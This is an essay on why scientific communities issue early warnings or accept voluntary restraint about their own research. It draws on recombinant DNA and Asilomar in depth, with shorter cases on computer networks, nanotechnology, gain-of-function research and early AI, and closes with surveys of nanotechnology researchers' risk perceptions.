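# What leads scientific communities to raise the risks of their own work

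## What it means for a field to warn about itself

Scientists and engineers sometimes warn the public that their own research could do serious harm. The best-known example is recombinant DNA, genetic material that biologists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, some of whom had developed the technique, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues throughout the world to put off certain experiments. Nobody had fallen ill, and no law required them to stop. In the letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues wrote that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

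Other communities have waited longer to warn about their own work. By the end of 1973, engineers on the ARPANET, the American research network from which the Internet grew, knew that intruders were getting into its computers. The board that oversaw the Internet published a statement on responsible conduct in January 1989, two months after a self-copying program spread to thousands of machines.

An *internal warning* here means a public statement, by people working in a field or close to it, that the field's own research could cause serious harm. This excludes private objections, even influential ones. In 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory privately objected to work that Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning with a monkey tumour virus. Berg shelved the work, and the objection set off the events that led to the 1974 letter. If Berg had ignored Pollack, historians might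 never have heard of the objection.

"Close to it" is looser. It includes a toxicologist who studies what tiny particles do to the lungs, even if she has never made one, but not a campaigning organisation such as ETC Group. *Size Matters!* (2003), the group's call for governments to impose a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles, was *outside scrutiny*, which means attention from the press, the public, legislators, courts or funders that could lead to control from outside.

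### Three thresholds

"The field warned about itself" can describe three events. One member may warn of the field's risks. An organised group or recognised body of the field may do so, which makes it a *collective warning*. Or researchers may accept *voluntary restraint*, meaning a pause, limit or safety rule that no law yet requires.

In the 1974 letter, scientists both issued a collective warning and asked for restraint, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A year earlier, in June 1973, a majority of those attending the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a regular meeting of specialists, voted to tell the presidents of two national academies about their concern. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote on the group's behalf that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They proposed a study committee but did not ask anyone to stop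 work.

A field can also restrain its work without warning about it, so it need not cross the thresholds in order. In January 2012 the leading researchers on H5N1 bird flu, some of whom had made strains that spread more easily between mammals, agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days. The Independent counted 39 signatories, who maintained that their laboratories were safe but acknowledged that the public was worried. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports that they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and their precautions.

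A warning or a restraint is *early* if it comes before serious harm and before outside compulsion, such as a law, a court order or a binding condition on funding. Neither condition has a sharp boundary. The flu researchers announced their pause a month after the United States government had asked two journals to withhold details of their experiments. A request is not compulsion, so the pause counts as early, but only barely. Acting early also does not reveal a motive, because people who expect compulsion have a reason to act before it arrives. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, asks whether the molecular biologists of the 1970s were visibly proactive merely to forestall stricter regulation.

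### Five fields

Pollack's private objection in 1971 led to the conference vote of 1973 and the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974. In February 1975, an international meeting at Asilomar, a California conference centre, replaced the moratorium with graded safety rules. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, issued guidelines in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, and none of the federal bills to control the work became law.

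In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973) warned fellow ARPANET engineers that passwords were easy to guess and that anyone with the right telephone number could get in. The worm of 2 November 1988, analyzed in Spafford's *The Internet Worm* (1989), disrupted normal activity for days. The Internet Activities Board then published *Ethics and the Internet* (1989). It dealt mostly with misuse, but the board also warned researchers that careless experiments could affect the whole network.

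In a 1986 book on nanotechnology, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines that build things atom by atom and a worst case, called "grey goo," in which self-copying machines run out of control. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, held a workshop in February 1999 to draft safety rules. *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version. In July 2004 two British academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, advised precautions against a different hazard, manufactured nanoparticles. They found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future.

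Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new properties, and the disputed ones could make a pathogen more dangerous. Flu researchers paused such work in January 2012. In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group (2014), with 18 original signatories, called for curtailing experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines might one day improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) later started its case for concern from this idea. In 2008 the AAAI, the field's main American scientific society, convened a panel on long-term futures. Its chairs reported in 2009 that the panel was on the whole sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems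 (Horvitz and Selman, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). Collective statements of concern came with a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015.

| Field | A member speaks | A group speaks | Researchers accept restraint | Harm or outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1971, in private | June 1973 | July 1974 | No known harm; bills in Congress later failed |
| Computer networks | December 1973 | October 1975 (a declassified defence report); January 1989 | No pause; conduct rules in January 1989 | Worm, November 1988 |
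| Nanotechnology | 1986 | June 2000 (self-copying machines); July 2004 (nanoparticles) | No pause; guidelines proposed in June 2000 | Campaign for a moratorium, April 2003 |
| Gain-of-function research | By January 2012 | July 2014 | January 2012 | Government request, December 2011; laboratory lapses, 2014 |
| Early artificial intelligence | 1965, as an argument more than an alarm | 2015 | No pause | No comparable harm by 2015 |

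The table lists an individual speaker for every field. The entry for artificial intelligence is doubtful, because Good was describing a possibility more than raising an alarm. The entry for computer networks is clear, because Metcalfe reported that intruders had crashed at least two major machines in recent weeks and that two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password of another. Pollack could describe only a chain of events that might follow if tumour-virus genes got into a common gut bacterium. Yet within three years of Pollack's objection his field had stopped a class of experiments, while Metcalfe's memo led to nothing comparable. Both fields had someone who noticed a danger, so the question is why colleagues take up some warnings and not others.

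### Self-governance without a warning

Public warnings are only a small part of how scientists govern themselves. Sundaram, who studies the governance of biology, objects to treating governance as a choice between top-down control and leaving researchers alone. Sundaram uses the term for all the ways people shape a technology, including how they train students, what a professional society expects of its members and which funding a laboratory accepts.

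The main example is DIY-bio, biology that people practise outside universities and companies. In interviews, Sundaram found community laboratories that screen applicants, require members to work in pairs or groups, and make a code of ethics a condition of joining, unlike the lone amateurs assembling germs in garages that some outsiders picture. In 2020 leaders of several such laboratories published a biosafety handbook with policy and safety specialists. They took these steps without announcing that amateur biology was dangerous, so by the thresholds above this is restraint without a warning. The interviewees had a reason to appear careful, since, as Sundaram notes, practitioners want others to see them behaving responsibly. But laboratories that enforce a code of ethics on admission are doing more than claiming to be responsible.

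AI researchers have used a similarly wide range of tools. Sundaram cites open letters, the 23 principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, and a rule introduced in 2020 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that required authors to submit a statement of their work's ethical aspects and likely effects on society. Sundaram thinks the habit of treating the 1975 meeting as the ideal shows how poorly people understand good self-governance.

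A field with no collective warning in the table may still have careful laboratories. Even a famous warning may leave out large questions, as when the organisers at Asilomar kept biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. Dates of public statements are a good place to start because they are the easiest thing to compare across fields, but that doesn't make them a measure of responsibility.

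### Six candidate predictors

A *predictor* is a feature of a field or its surroundings that makes an early warning from within the field more or less likely. The five histories suggest six predictors.

What scientists notice about a technology seems to depend on whether they create it (*upstream* scientists) or study its effects on health, the environment or society (*downstream* scientists). Peterson (2010) reports in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that many of the first people to recombine DNA were biochemists with little training in handling germs, and that microbiologists had to point out the hazard to them. Several signatories of the 2014 statement on pathogens worked in schools of public health. Sundaram likewise finds that safety concerns about pathogen research have usually come from neighbouring fields such as epidemiology.

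A *salient disaster* is a harmful event, or a near miss, that the field sees as caused by work like its own. The Cambridge Working Group, for example, opened its statement with recent lapses involving smallpox, anthrax and bird flu in American laboratories. Outside scrutiny is a separate influence because it can build up where nothing has gone wrong, as it did over nanoparticles in 2003. Fear of regulation may push researchers to speak first or to defend the work, and it is hard to predict which. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that the wish to escape association with the grey goo scenario had led scientists to issue false denials of his original ideas.

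*Perceived power* is how strongly the field's members believe that the technology can cause serious harm, or soon will be able to. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that members of the 2008–09 panel on artificial intelligence saw no great urgency and found warnings from outside the field alarmist. About five years later, many researchers had changed their minds, mainly, Selman thought, because machine perception had begun to work.

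A field's perceived power is distinct from its *institutional maturity*, meaning how large, settled, commercial and internally divided it has become, though the two are easy to confuse. Recombinant DNA in 1974 was a powerful technique in a young field. Berg could gather much of the field's leadership around a table at MIT, and the National Institutes of Health paid for most of the work. Forty years later, the Cambridge Working Group faced organised opposition from other scientists. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* describes their defence of the research.

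Speaking up can also be risky for scientists. Sundaram observes that established scientists often have private concerns they are uneasy about voicing. A doctoral student has more to lose, because the head of the laboratory controls the money, the materials and the direction of research.

### Limits of the comparison

Six possible explanations are too many to test with five fields. If each predictor were simply present or absent, there would be 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and five fields could cover at most five of them.

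In the case of recombinant DNA, it is hard to tell whether the microbiologists' alarm was enough to bring about the moratorium, because other conditions may have contributed. Peterson recounts that opposition to the Vietnam War had made many American scientists readier to question what their work was for. Bioethics was taking shape as a discipline, with the Hastings Center founded in 1969. Tumour viruses, which Berg planned to use, were already among the few things for which laboratories had mandatory safety standards. The field was also small. Isolating the effect of the alarm would require a case in which the same microbiologists raised it without these other conditions, and no such case exists. Comparing cases can suggest which causes mattered, and can sometimes show that one wasn't necessary, but it can't determine how much each contributed.

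The choice of cases also introduces bias. People remember Asilomar because it is unusual. Time's *Doomsday*, a magazine account of the moratorium, found no similar self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. Later groups also drew on Asilomar. The nanotechnology workshop cited Asilomar's guidelines as proof that advance preparation can work, the AI panel of 2008–09 modelled a meeting on it, and the Cambridge Working Group asked for a modern version. The five cases are therefore not independent, and some of what looks like a common cause may be imitation.

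A field can also seem silent because its warnings are missing from the public record. Around 1970, a task force advising the US Department of Defense examined the security of shared computer systems. Officials classified its report, RAND's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, as Confidential, partly because the participation of government agencies might make it look like official policy. The report stayed classified until October 1975, so anyone surveying the field in 1974 would have missed the experts' written concerns. Whether a defence study counts as a warning from the networking community is a matter of judgement, so the table gives both dates.

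An early warning can be wrong. According to the National Library of Medicine, experience with recombinant DNA showed within a few years that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected. In a 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations magazine, Berg said the moratorium had been right "in that time and place" but that he did not know whether he would call for it again. By 2004 Drexler was calling grey goo "an obsolete distraction" because later designs for molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines, though he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits in 1986 and leave out the risks. Both men spoke before the evidence could show whether they were right, as anyone who warns early must. The predictors can therefore indicate at most when scientists are likely to warn about their own field, not whether the warning is correct.

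## How one objection became a moratorium: molecular biology, 1971–1976

To recombine DNA, biologists cut it at chosen points with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria make, and join a piece of it to DNA from another organism. In the early experiments they usually spliced the foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its main chromosome, and put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common gut bacterium. As the bacteria multiplied, they copied the foreign gene too. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist who helped invent the method, described moving genes into *E. coli* from an unrelated bacterium and then from a toad. He called the results chimeras, after the mythical animal that was part lion, part goat and part serpent.

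With this method a biologist could make many copies of a single gene and find out what it did. But the choice of host also carried a risk. Berg's committee pointed out in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that *E. coli* can exchange DNA with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a new gene might spread far beyond the laboratory.

### Mertz's summer course

Janet Mertz joined Paul Berg's laboratory as a graduate student in December 1970. She came from MIT, where she had taken a class in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed the medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg's group was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz planned to splice SV40 genes into a plasmid and grow them in *E. coli*.

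Mertz had little experience with animal cells, so Berg recommended her for a three-week course at Cold Spring Harbor in June 1971. The instructor, Robert Pollack, led a discussion of safety, and Mertz described her plan. Pollack called Berg on 28 June. Berg recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg* that Pollack thought her plan was the most dangerous experiment anybody could do, because it would put genes known to cause cancer in animals into a bacterium that lives in people.

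SV40 already had a troubling history. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that it had contaminated some lots of polio vaccine, and that a survey in 1961–62 found antibodies to it in many people who had received the vaccine. (Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, when it issued its rules for recombinant DNA.)

Berg was annoyed and argued back, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study based partly on interviews with participants and partly on the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 history. But Berg also consulted colleagues, and most reacted badly to the plan. He spent an evening discussing it with David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT. They thought harm was unlikely but could not argue that the probability was zero. That autumn Berg told his group to postpone putting the virus DNA into bacteria. Mertz had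 made up her mind within about a week, although the experiment was to be her thesis. She later said she did not want to be responsible for such a danger even if the chance was one in 10³⁰.

Pollack's objection might never have reached Berg if Mertz had not gone to Cold Spring Harbor to learn cell culture. Berg might also have dismissed it, as he had a broader one. In the autumn of 1970 Maxine Singer, a biochemist at NIH, had invited him to dinner with Leon Kass, who wrote on the ethics of biology. Kass sent Berg a letter afterwards with questions about genetic engineering that he thought scientists should discuss soon. Berg was unpersuaded and thought many of the fears were red herrings. Less than a year later he gave up a planned experiment because Pollack had described one way it might hurt people. Pollack's objection was more specific than Kass's, but that may not fully explain why Berg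 accepted it, since colleagues he respected also supported it.

### Berg's private pause

Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory, and the customs of the field made it hard for individual scientists to remain cautious. In August 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, gave a talk on hybrids of SV40 and adenovirus, a virus that causes respiratory infections. Unlike most earlier hybrids, these could reproduce on their own. Lewis was reluctant to share them unless the recipients accepted precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor, confronted him after the talk. In Krimsky's account, which Grace quotes, Watson threatened to complain to the head of NIH, to *Science* and to Congress. Lewis sent samples the next month. He kept pressing his superiors for a rule on sharing such viruses, and Fredrickson reports that NIH eventually adopted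 precautions.

Berg meanwhile asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on tumour viruses. About 100 scientists, nearly all American, met at Asilomar in January 1973, two years before the famous conference there. They invited no press. The scientists found no evidence that any known virus caused human cancer. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

Participants disagree about the effect of this first meeting. Berg told Grace that it had aroused people's concerns, which increased enthusiasm for the second. Lewis told Fredrickson that he came away less worried about laboratory viruses. The meeting's clearest contribution was a group of people who had discussed safety together, and according to the National Library of Medicine, Berg drew on them when he needed a committee in 1974.

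By then the technique had become much easier. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated a restriction enzyme called EcoRI, and Mertz found that it leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will join. The older method had required several enzymes and unusual skill. Berg told Grace that the new one could literally be a high-school experiment. That September about 50 molecular biologists from 12 countries met in Basel and spent an evening discussing the uses and possible hazards of such enzymes. Fredrickson mentions no action that followed.

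In the summer of 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put toad genes into *E. coli*. Yi describes this as the kind of cloning experiment that the safety concerns had kept Mertz from doing. The restraint in Berg's laboratory had delayed her work but had not slowed the field.

### Two votes in New Hampshire

At the Gordon Conference in June 1973, Boyer told the audience that he and Cohen had used EcoRI to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. By one account that Fredrickson cites, Cohen had made Boyer promise not to mention their work. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Late that afternoon, two researchers from the molecular biology laboratory in Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Singer and Dieter Soll of Yale, to make time to discuss hazards. With only half a day of the conference left, the chairs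 put the discussion first on the last morning, and those still present voted within about half an hour.

In a letter that Grace quotes, Singer recalled that those at the meeting voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences and then, by a smaller but still substantial majority, to publish that letter in *Science*. The second vote may have been more important, because the academy could have taken its time answering a private letter, and scientists who had missed the meeting might never have heard of it.

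In an early draft of their letter, Singer and Soll stated that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous". Berg thought this too strong, because nobody knew whether they were hazardous, and suggested softer wording. The published letter said only that some hybrids might prove hazardous, as Fredrickson reports.

That same year, Cohen and Boyer drafted a sentence for their paper on the toad genes advising readers to consider the potential biohazards of such experiments carefully. According to a history that Grace quotes, a reviewer called it "a vague ominous warning", pointed out that they had no information about any danger, and urged them to remove it, which they did. The conference had no better evidence, but it could publish its concern without satisfying a reviewer.

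### From a committee to a moratorium

The academy could have dropped the matter, but its president, Philip Handler, passed the letter to a newly formed division, the Assembly of Life Sciences. Paul Marks, who chaired its medical section, agreed that the Assembly should set up a committee, but Fredrickson quotes him as equally concerned about "unreasonably gloomy predictions". Singer suggested Berg when asked who might lead the committee.

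Berg met six colleagues at MIT on 17 April 1974. They first agreed to hold an international conference the following February. They then realised that some risky experiments would be done before then, since other researchers were about to try putting DNA from herpes viruses into *E. coli*. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

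In the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
- linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

For a third type of experiment, putting animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. In an interview that Grace quotes from Krimsky's history, Baltimore later said that the committee took a weaker line on these experiments because the arguments about them were more convoluted and a strong line would have made the statement harder to accept.

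Cohen, Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness also signed. According to the letter's notes, all four had done the new experiments that prompted the concern, so some of the signatories were among those with the most to lose from a pause. Krimsky wrote that the list of names "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". The academy's backing also made it harder for colleagues to dismiss the request as the impulse of a few Americans.

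Baltimore had doubted that such a small group could bring about a moratorium, and nobody had the power to punish a laboratory that ignored it. The moratorium still held, although Grace finds that many scientists disagreed with it. The committee had made compliance fairly easy by leaving most molecular biology unrestricted and promising a meeting early the next year to reconsider.

### Asilomar, February 1975

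Berg chose the participants himself. Fredrickson counts about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries, along with 16 invited journalists who agreed not to file stories until the conference ended. Experts spent most of the time giving technical talks to one another. After three days Berg could see no consensus forming.

Berg credits two developments with changing this. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, proposed working with crippled bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists who disagreed about whether an experiment was dangerous could then discuss how to contain it. The second was a session on law and ethics on the last evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor at Indiana University who had asked Berg for a chance to speak, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. The audience learned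 that workplace-safety law could bring government inspectors into their laboratories, and Berg told Grace that some of the listeners "blanched".

The organisers presented a draft statement the next morning. They had decided not to hold a vote because they expected to lose, and Berg described the document as their own report to the academy. Brenner then asked for a vote, and Berg agreed to a show of hands. One observer never saw more than five or six hands raised in opposition.

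Cohen recalled that people at the meeting who disagreed were afraid to say so. He voted against the organisers and remembered seeing only two others do the same, Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but then changed his mind. Cohen's account is compatible with a lopsided result, because participants voted by a show of hands in front of the field's leaders and may have hidden their doubts. Some participants also complained that the organisers changed the text after the vote.

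*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers' published statement, praised the potential of the new techniques before turning to the hazards. Along with the graded safety rules, it advised against a few experiments that the organisers thought no existing laboratory could contain.

### Rules, money and a city council

An NIH advisory committee spent more than a year turning these recommendations into detailed guidelines. Forty-eight biologists signed a petition condemning its July 1975 draft, which they said lowered safety standards. The committee revised the draft, and NIH issued the final version in the summer of 1976.

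According to the National Library of Medicine, the guidelines set a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. EK2 required a weakened strain of which no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 added feeding tests in animals to check that the strain was safe.

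The guidelines were not law, but a laboratory that broke them could lose its NIH money. Baltimore told Grace that NIH then supplied more than 90 per cent of research funds, and that some private funders also insisted on the rules. Companies without NIH grants were free to ignore the rules, but Baltimore and Berg both recalled that industry complied. Berg thought companies did so more strictly than almost any university, because a company that broke the rules risked protests from its neighbours. Yi does mention a breach, however, at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene.

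The guidelines also failed to end the dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. Singer defended them at city council hearings in the summer of 1976, but the council replaced biologists' voluntary restraint with a mandatory three-month ban on the research, which it later extended to six months. It created a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

Members of Congress were considering controls too, and the activist group Science for the People sued NIH for issuing the guidelines without an environmental impact statement. Berg believed that openness had won scientists a good deal of public trust. But in an interview that Grace quotes, he said the federal bills failed because Congress lost interest once Genentech, the company Boyer had helped to found, began selling shares and everyone could see that the technique would make money.

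### Which conditions came early enough

Grace lists eleven factors that participants or observers considered important. The list relies heavily on people's memories of a success. MIRI, the AI-risk research institute that published the study, noted that nobody had independently vetted the study's conclusions. Dates can partly check the list, since a condition that arose after July 1974 cannot have caused the moratorium.

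Dworkin's talk may well have pushed a divided meeting towards rules, but it came too late to cause the moratorium, which was already seven months old. Scientists obeyed the 1976 guidelines largely because NIH could withhold grants. That power explains less about the moratorium, which NIH did not enforce, although scientists who depended on one funder may have preferred not to defy a committee with official backing.

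Fear of legislation was plain at Asilomar, where Brenner repeatedly warned that the government would step in if the scientists did nothing. In 1976 Singer wrote that she and her colleagues were trying to stop any interest in legislation. But the record of 1971–73 offers little sign that this fear motivated Mertz, Pollack or the two researchers who approached Singer and Soll. Singer recalled that some older scientists at the Gordon Conference worried about restrictions on research, but for them this was a reason to keep quiet.

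Political activism played a part from the start. Mertz described herself as a product of MIT's radical years. Baltimore said he had put his energy into anti-war politics, found himself ineffective, and concluded that he should work on problems in the field he knew best. Both were decisive early on, Mertz by giving up her own project and Baltimore by advising Berg to give up his. But physicists and engineers lived through the same protests, so activism alone cannot explain why molecular biologists paused their own experiments.

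The evidence on whether bioethicists influenced these scientists is mixed. Richard Roblin, who signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, had already published an essay on the responsible use of gene therapy. Singer's husband Daniel, a lawyer, was active in the Hastings Center and spoke at the conference. After the dinner in 1970, Kass recommended, among other things, writing to a journal to draw attention to ethical problems, which Singer did three years later. Grace could not establish that Kass's advice influenced Singer, and it had not persuaded Berg.

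There is a stronger case that the arrival of biochemists untrained in handling germs raised concern. Berg recalled that they were used to sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. EcoRI then made the technique easy enough for almost anybody to use. Krimsky found that leading scientists grew more troubled once people without exceptional skill could do the same work. These scientists may have judged correctly that untrained people would have more accidents, and they may also have been readier to see danger in other laboratories than in their own.

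The danger was also near, because the scientists were discussing experiments that somebody intended to do within months, with organisms they could name. Baltimore told Grace that people at Asilomar spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The prospect of the herpes experiments led Berg's committee to go from planning a conference to asking for a halt.

The field's small size and the signatories' standing probably did more to help the moratorium succeed than to raise the original alarm. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about catastrophic risks, argues that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today because the community is far larger and commercial competition is more intense. Some competition existed even then. According to Yi, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew about it.

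### What the organisers left out

Krimsky objected that the agenda at Asilomar left out commercial uses and misuses as well as weapons and human genetic engineering. He also criticised the choice of participants. Most came from fields that stood to gain from the research, few from the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. Krimsky believed the organisers' foremost concern was to keep control of the issues, which they would have risked losing by inviting a wider group. He cited their refusal to publish one working group's report in full because they feared readers would take it for a minority report.

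Yi counts J. Benjamin Hurlbut among the later scholars who make related criticisms, faulting the participants for treating risk as a technical matter and excluding wider moral and social questions. In *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016), Baskin, Gatter and colleagues judge the scientists much more favourably, crediting them with genuine concern for public health and with an openness to other disciplines, the press and the public that nobody has matched since. The two sides are partly describing different aspects of the process. Journalists could ask questions and join the discussions, but Berg had chosen who attended, and his committee wrote the recommendations.

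The organisers have defended the meeting's narrow agenda against critics several times. Berg and Singer wrote that time was short and that it was premature to debate applications that were speculative and far from imminent. Berg expected people to take up the other issues as they became "imminent and estimable". He also told Grace that scientists had little control over germ warfare, and Baltimore said they felt unqualified to settle moral questions for everyone else. Both men believed the narrow agenda helped the meeting succeed. Berg contrasted the meeting with conferences on embryonic stem cells, where people who disagreed about when life begins could not agree on anything.

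That is a reasonable defence for leaving out human genetic engineering, which was still remote, but a poor one for leaving out commerce. Stanford had applied for its patent three months earlier, the drug company Eli Lilly had sent people to Asilomar because it made insulin, and clinical trials of recombinant insulin began in 1980. It also doesn't address Krimsky's complaint about who was making the decisions.

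Some participants did consider weapons. One working group called for an international treaty to ban genetically altered microbes for military use, and Baltimore wrote to the American arms-control agency in May 1975 to ask whether the existing convention covered them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer biological weapons. Baltimore still thinks natural germs would make more promising weapons than engineered ones. But the geneticist George Church told Grace that the people at Asilomar should have been thinking about deliberate misuse.

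### The accident that never came

The accidental epidemic Pollack feared never happened. By 2004, Berg wrote, scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. They had also learned that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. NIH relaxed its guidelines as the evidence came in.

At least one scientist, Bernard Davis of Harvard, had anticipated this. In September 1974 he wrote to Berg that such recombinants must arise constantly in nature, including in the human gut, and that any with an advantage would already be widespread. By this argument, only laboratory workers were at risk. Berg replied that the committee had no data and that caution was sensible. Later experience supported Davis, and many of Berg's colleagues now say they should have known better.

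The harmless outcome is weak evidence against the decision, because the committee had expected it. Berg told Grace that its members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none of them could say the risk was zero. If they had put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, for example, they would have been 99 per cent confident of the safe record that followed. Whether the pause was worthwhile depends on how likely a disaster seemed in 1974, how bad it might have been, how much of the harm the precautions would have prevented, and how much was lost through the delay. Watson thought the loss was large, and complained that he had spent a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science.

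The safe record also doesn't show whether the precautions would have worked. Church and his colleagues later tested some of the weakened *E. coli* strains and found that they could survive on the contents of broken wild *E. coli* cells, which are plentiful in sewers and the gut. If the genes had been dangerous, one of the main safeguards would have been weaker than its designers believed.

Experienced microbiologists had been appalled to see students pour gallons of live culture down the drain. The guidelines forced biochemists to learn safer methods. Even if the danger was not real, these methods protected them from the natural germs they were already handling.

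## Who notices the danger: those who build and those who study effects

Microbiologists had to alert the first gene-splicers to the hazard in their own work. Social scientists have since asked whether this happens in other fields. They expect the scientists who make a technology (upstream) to see less danger in it than those who study its effects (downstream). If they are right, scientists in a field made up only of builders will be slow to warn about its risks, even if they are conscientious.

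Most of the evidence comes from nanotechnology, which uses particles and structures so small that a substance can behave differently than it does in bulk. Nanoparticles tend to be more reactive, for example, and some can travel through the body and build up in organs. Engineers were making them before toxicologists knew how they affected the body, so researchers could ask both groups about the same materials.

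### Engineers and toxicologists

For a study published in 2007, M. C. Powell interviewed both scientists who build and scientists who study effects at an American research university. According to the summary by Bertoldo, Mays and colleagues in *Great deeds or great risks?* (2015), engineers, chemists, physicists and materials scientists tended to see no new or substantial risks, while most toxicologists, epidemiologists and other public-health scientists were concerned. Powell thought the first group saw their job as bringing about progress, while the second saw theirs as protecting the public.

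*Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017) draws on fieldwork by the anthropologist Mikael Johansson, who spent a year in a Swedish laboratory and another at two Californian universities. It also uses his interviews with 51 nanoscientists in Sweden, 23 in California and 29 Californian toxicologists.

Most of the nanoscientists, who were mainly electrical and physical engineers, did not think of their materials as a hazard. Some were fond of them. One compared carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, to a dress that everyone wants to own, and another said nanomaterials were like babies that needed educating. The toxicologists had watched nanoparticles kill cells. One, who was examining nanoclay, an ingredient of paint and toothpaste, showed Johansson a microscope image full of sharp needles. The toxicologist had started wearing a mask because of the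 needles.

Yet both groups followed the same safety rules, which other people had written for larger particles, because they saw following the rules as part of doing good science. They differed more in how they talked about risk than in how they handled it. That difference still matters here, because scientists can't warn the public about a danger they don't discuss.

Johansson did the Swedish interviews in 2003–04 and met the toxicologists in 2009. He first heard a scientist suggest that nanomaterials might be dangerous in June 2004, so five years of new research could explain some of the difference in concern between the Swedish engineers and the Californian toxicologists. The Californian engineers are a fairer comparison, and according to Johansson and Boholm most of them were unconcerned too.

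Larger surveys have found the same order. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues surveyed 404 American and Canadian experts online for *Scientists versus Regulators* (2014). Nanoscientists and engineers perceived the least risk, and those responsible for assessing and regulating nanomaterials perceived the most.

Bertoldo and colleagues looked more closely at training. They emailed 758 people with a professional interest in nanotechnology, mostly through the mailing list of a European network of safety projects, and 163 (about 21 per cent) replied. Respondents rated 13 statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree). Scientists from different backgrounds did not differ significantly on the benefits of nanotechnology. Those trained in physics or chemistry averaged about 3.0 on the risks, while those trained in toxicology, the life sciences or the social sciences averaged 3.8 or 3.9,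 with engineers and environmental scientists in between. The more worried scientists were therefore about as enthusiastic about the benefits as the others.

Unlike Beaudrie and colleagues, Bertoldo and colleagues found that a person's job made no significant difference. But only about 6 per cent of their respondents, perhaps ten people, were regulators, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Their sample may also understate the gap between people with different training, since a physicist who joins a safety mailing list has probably thought more about hazards than most physicists have.

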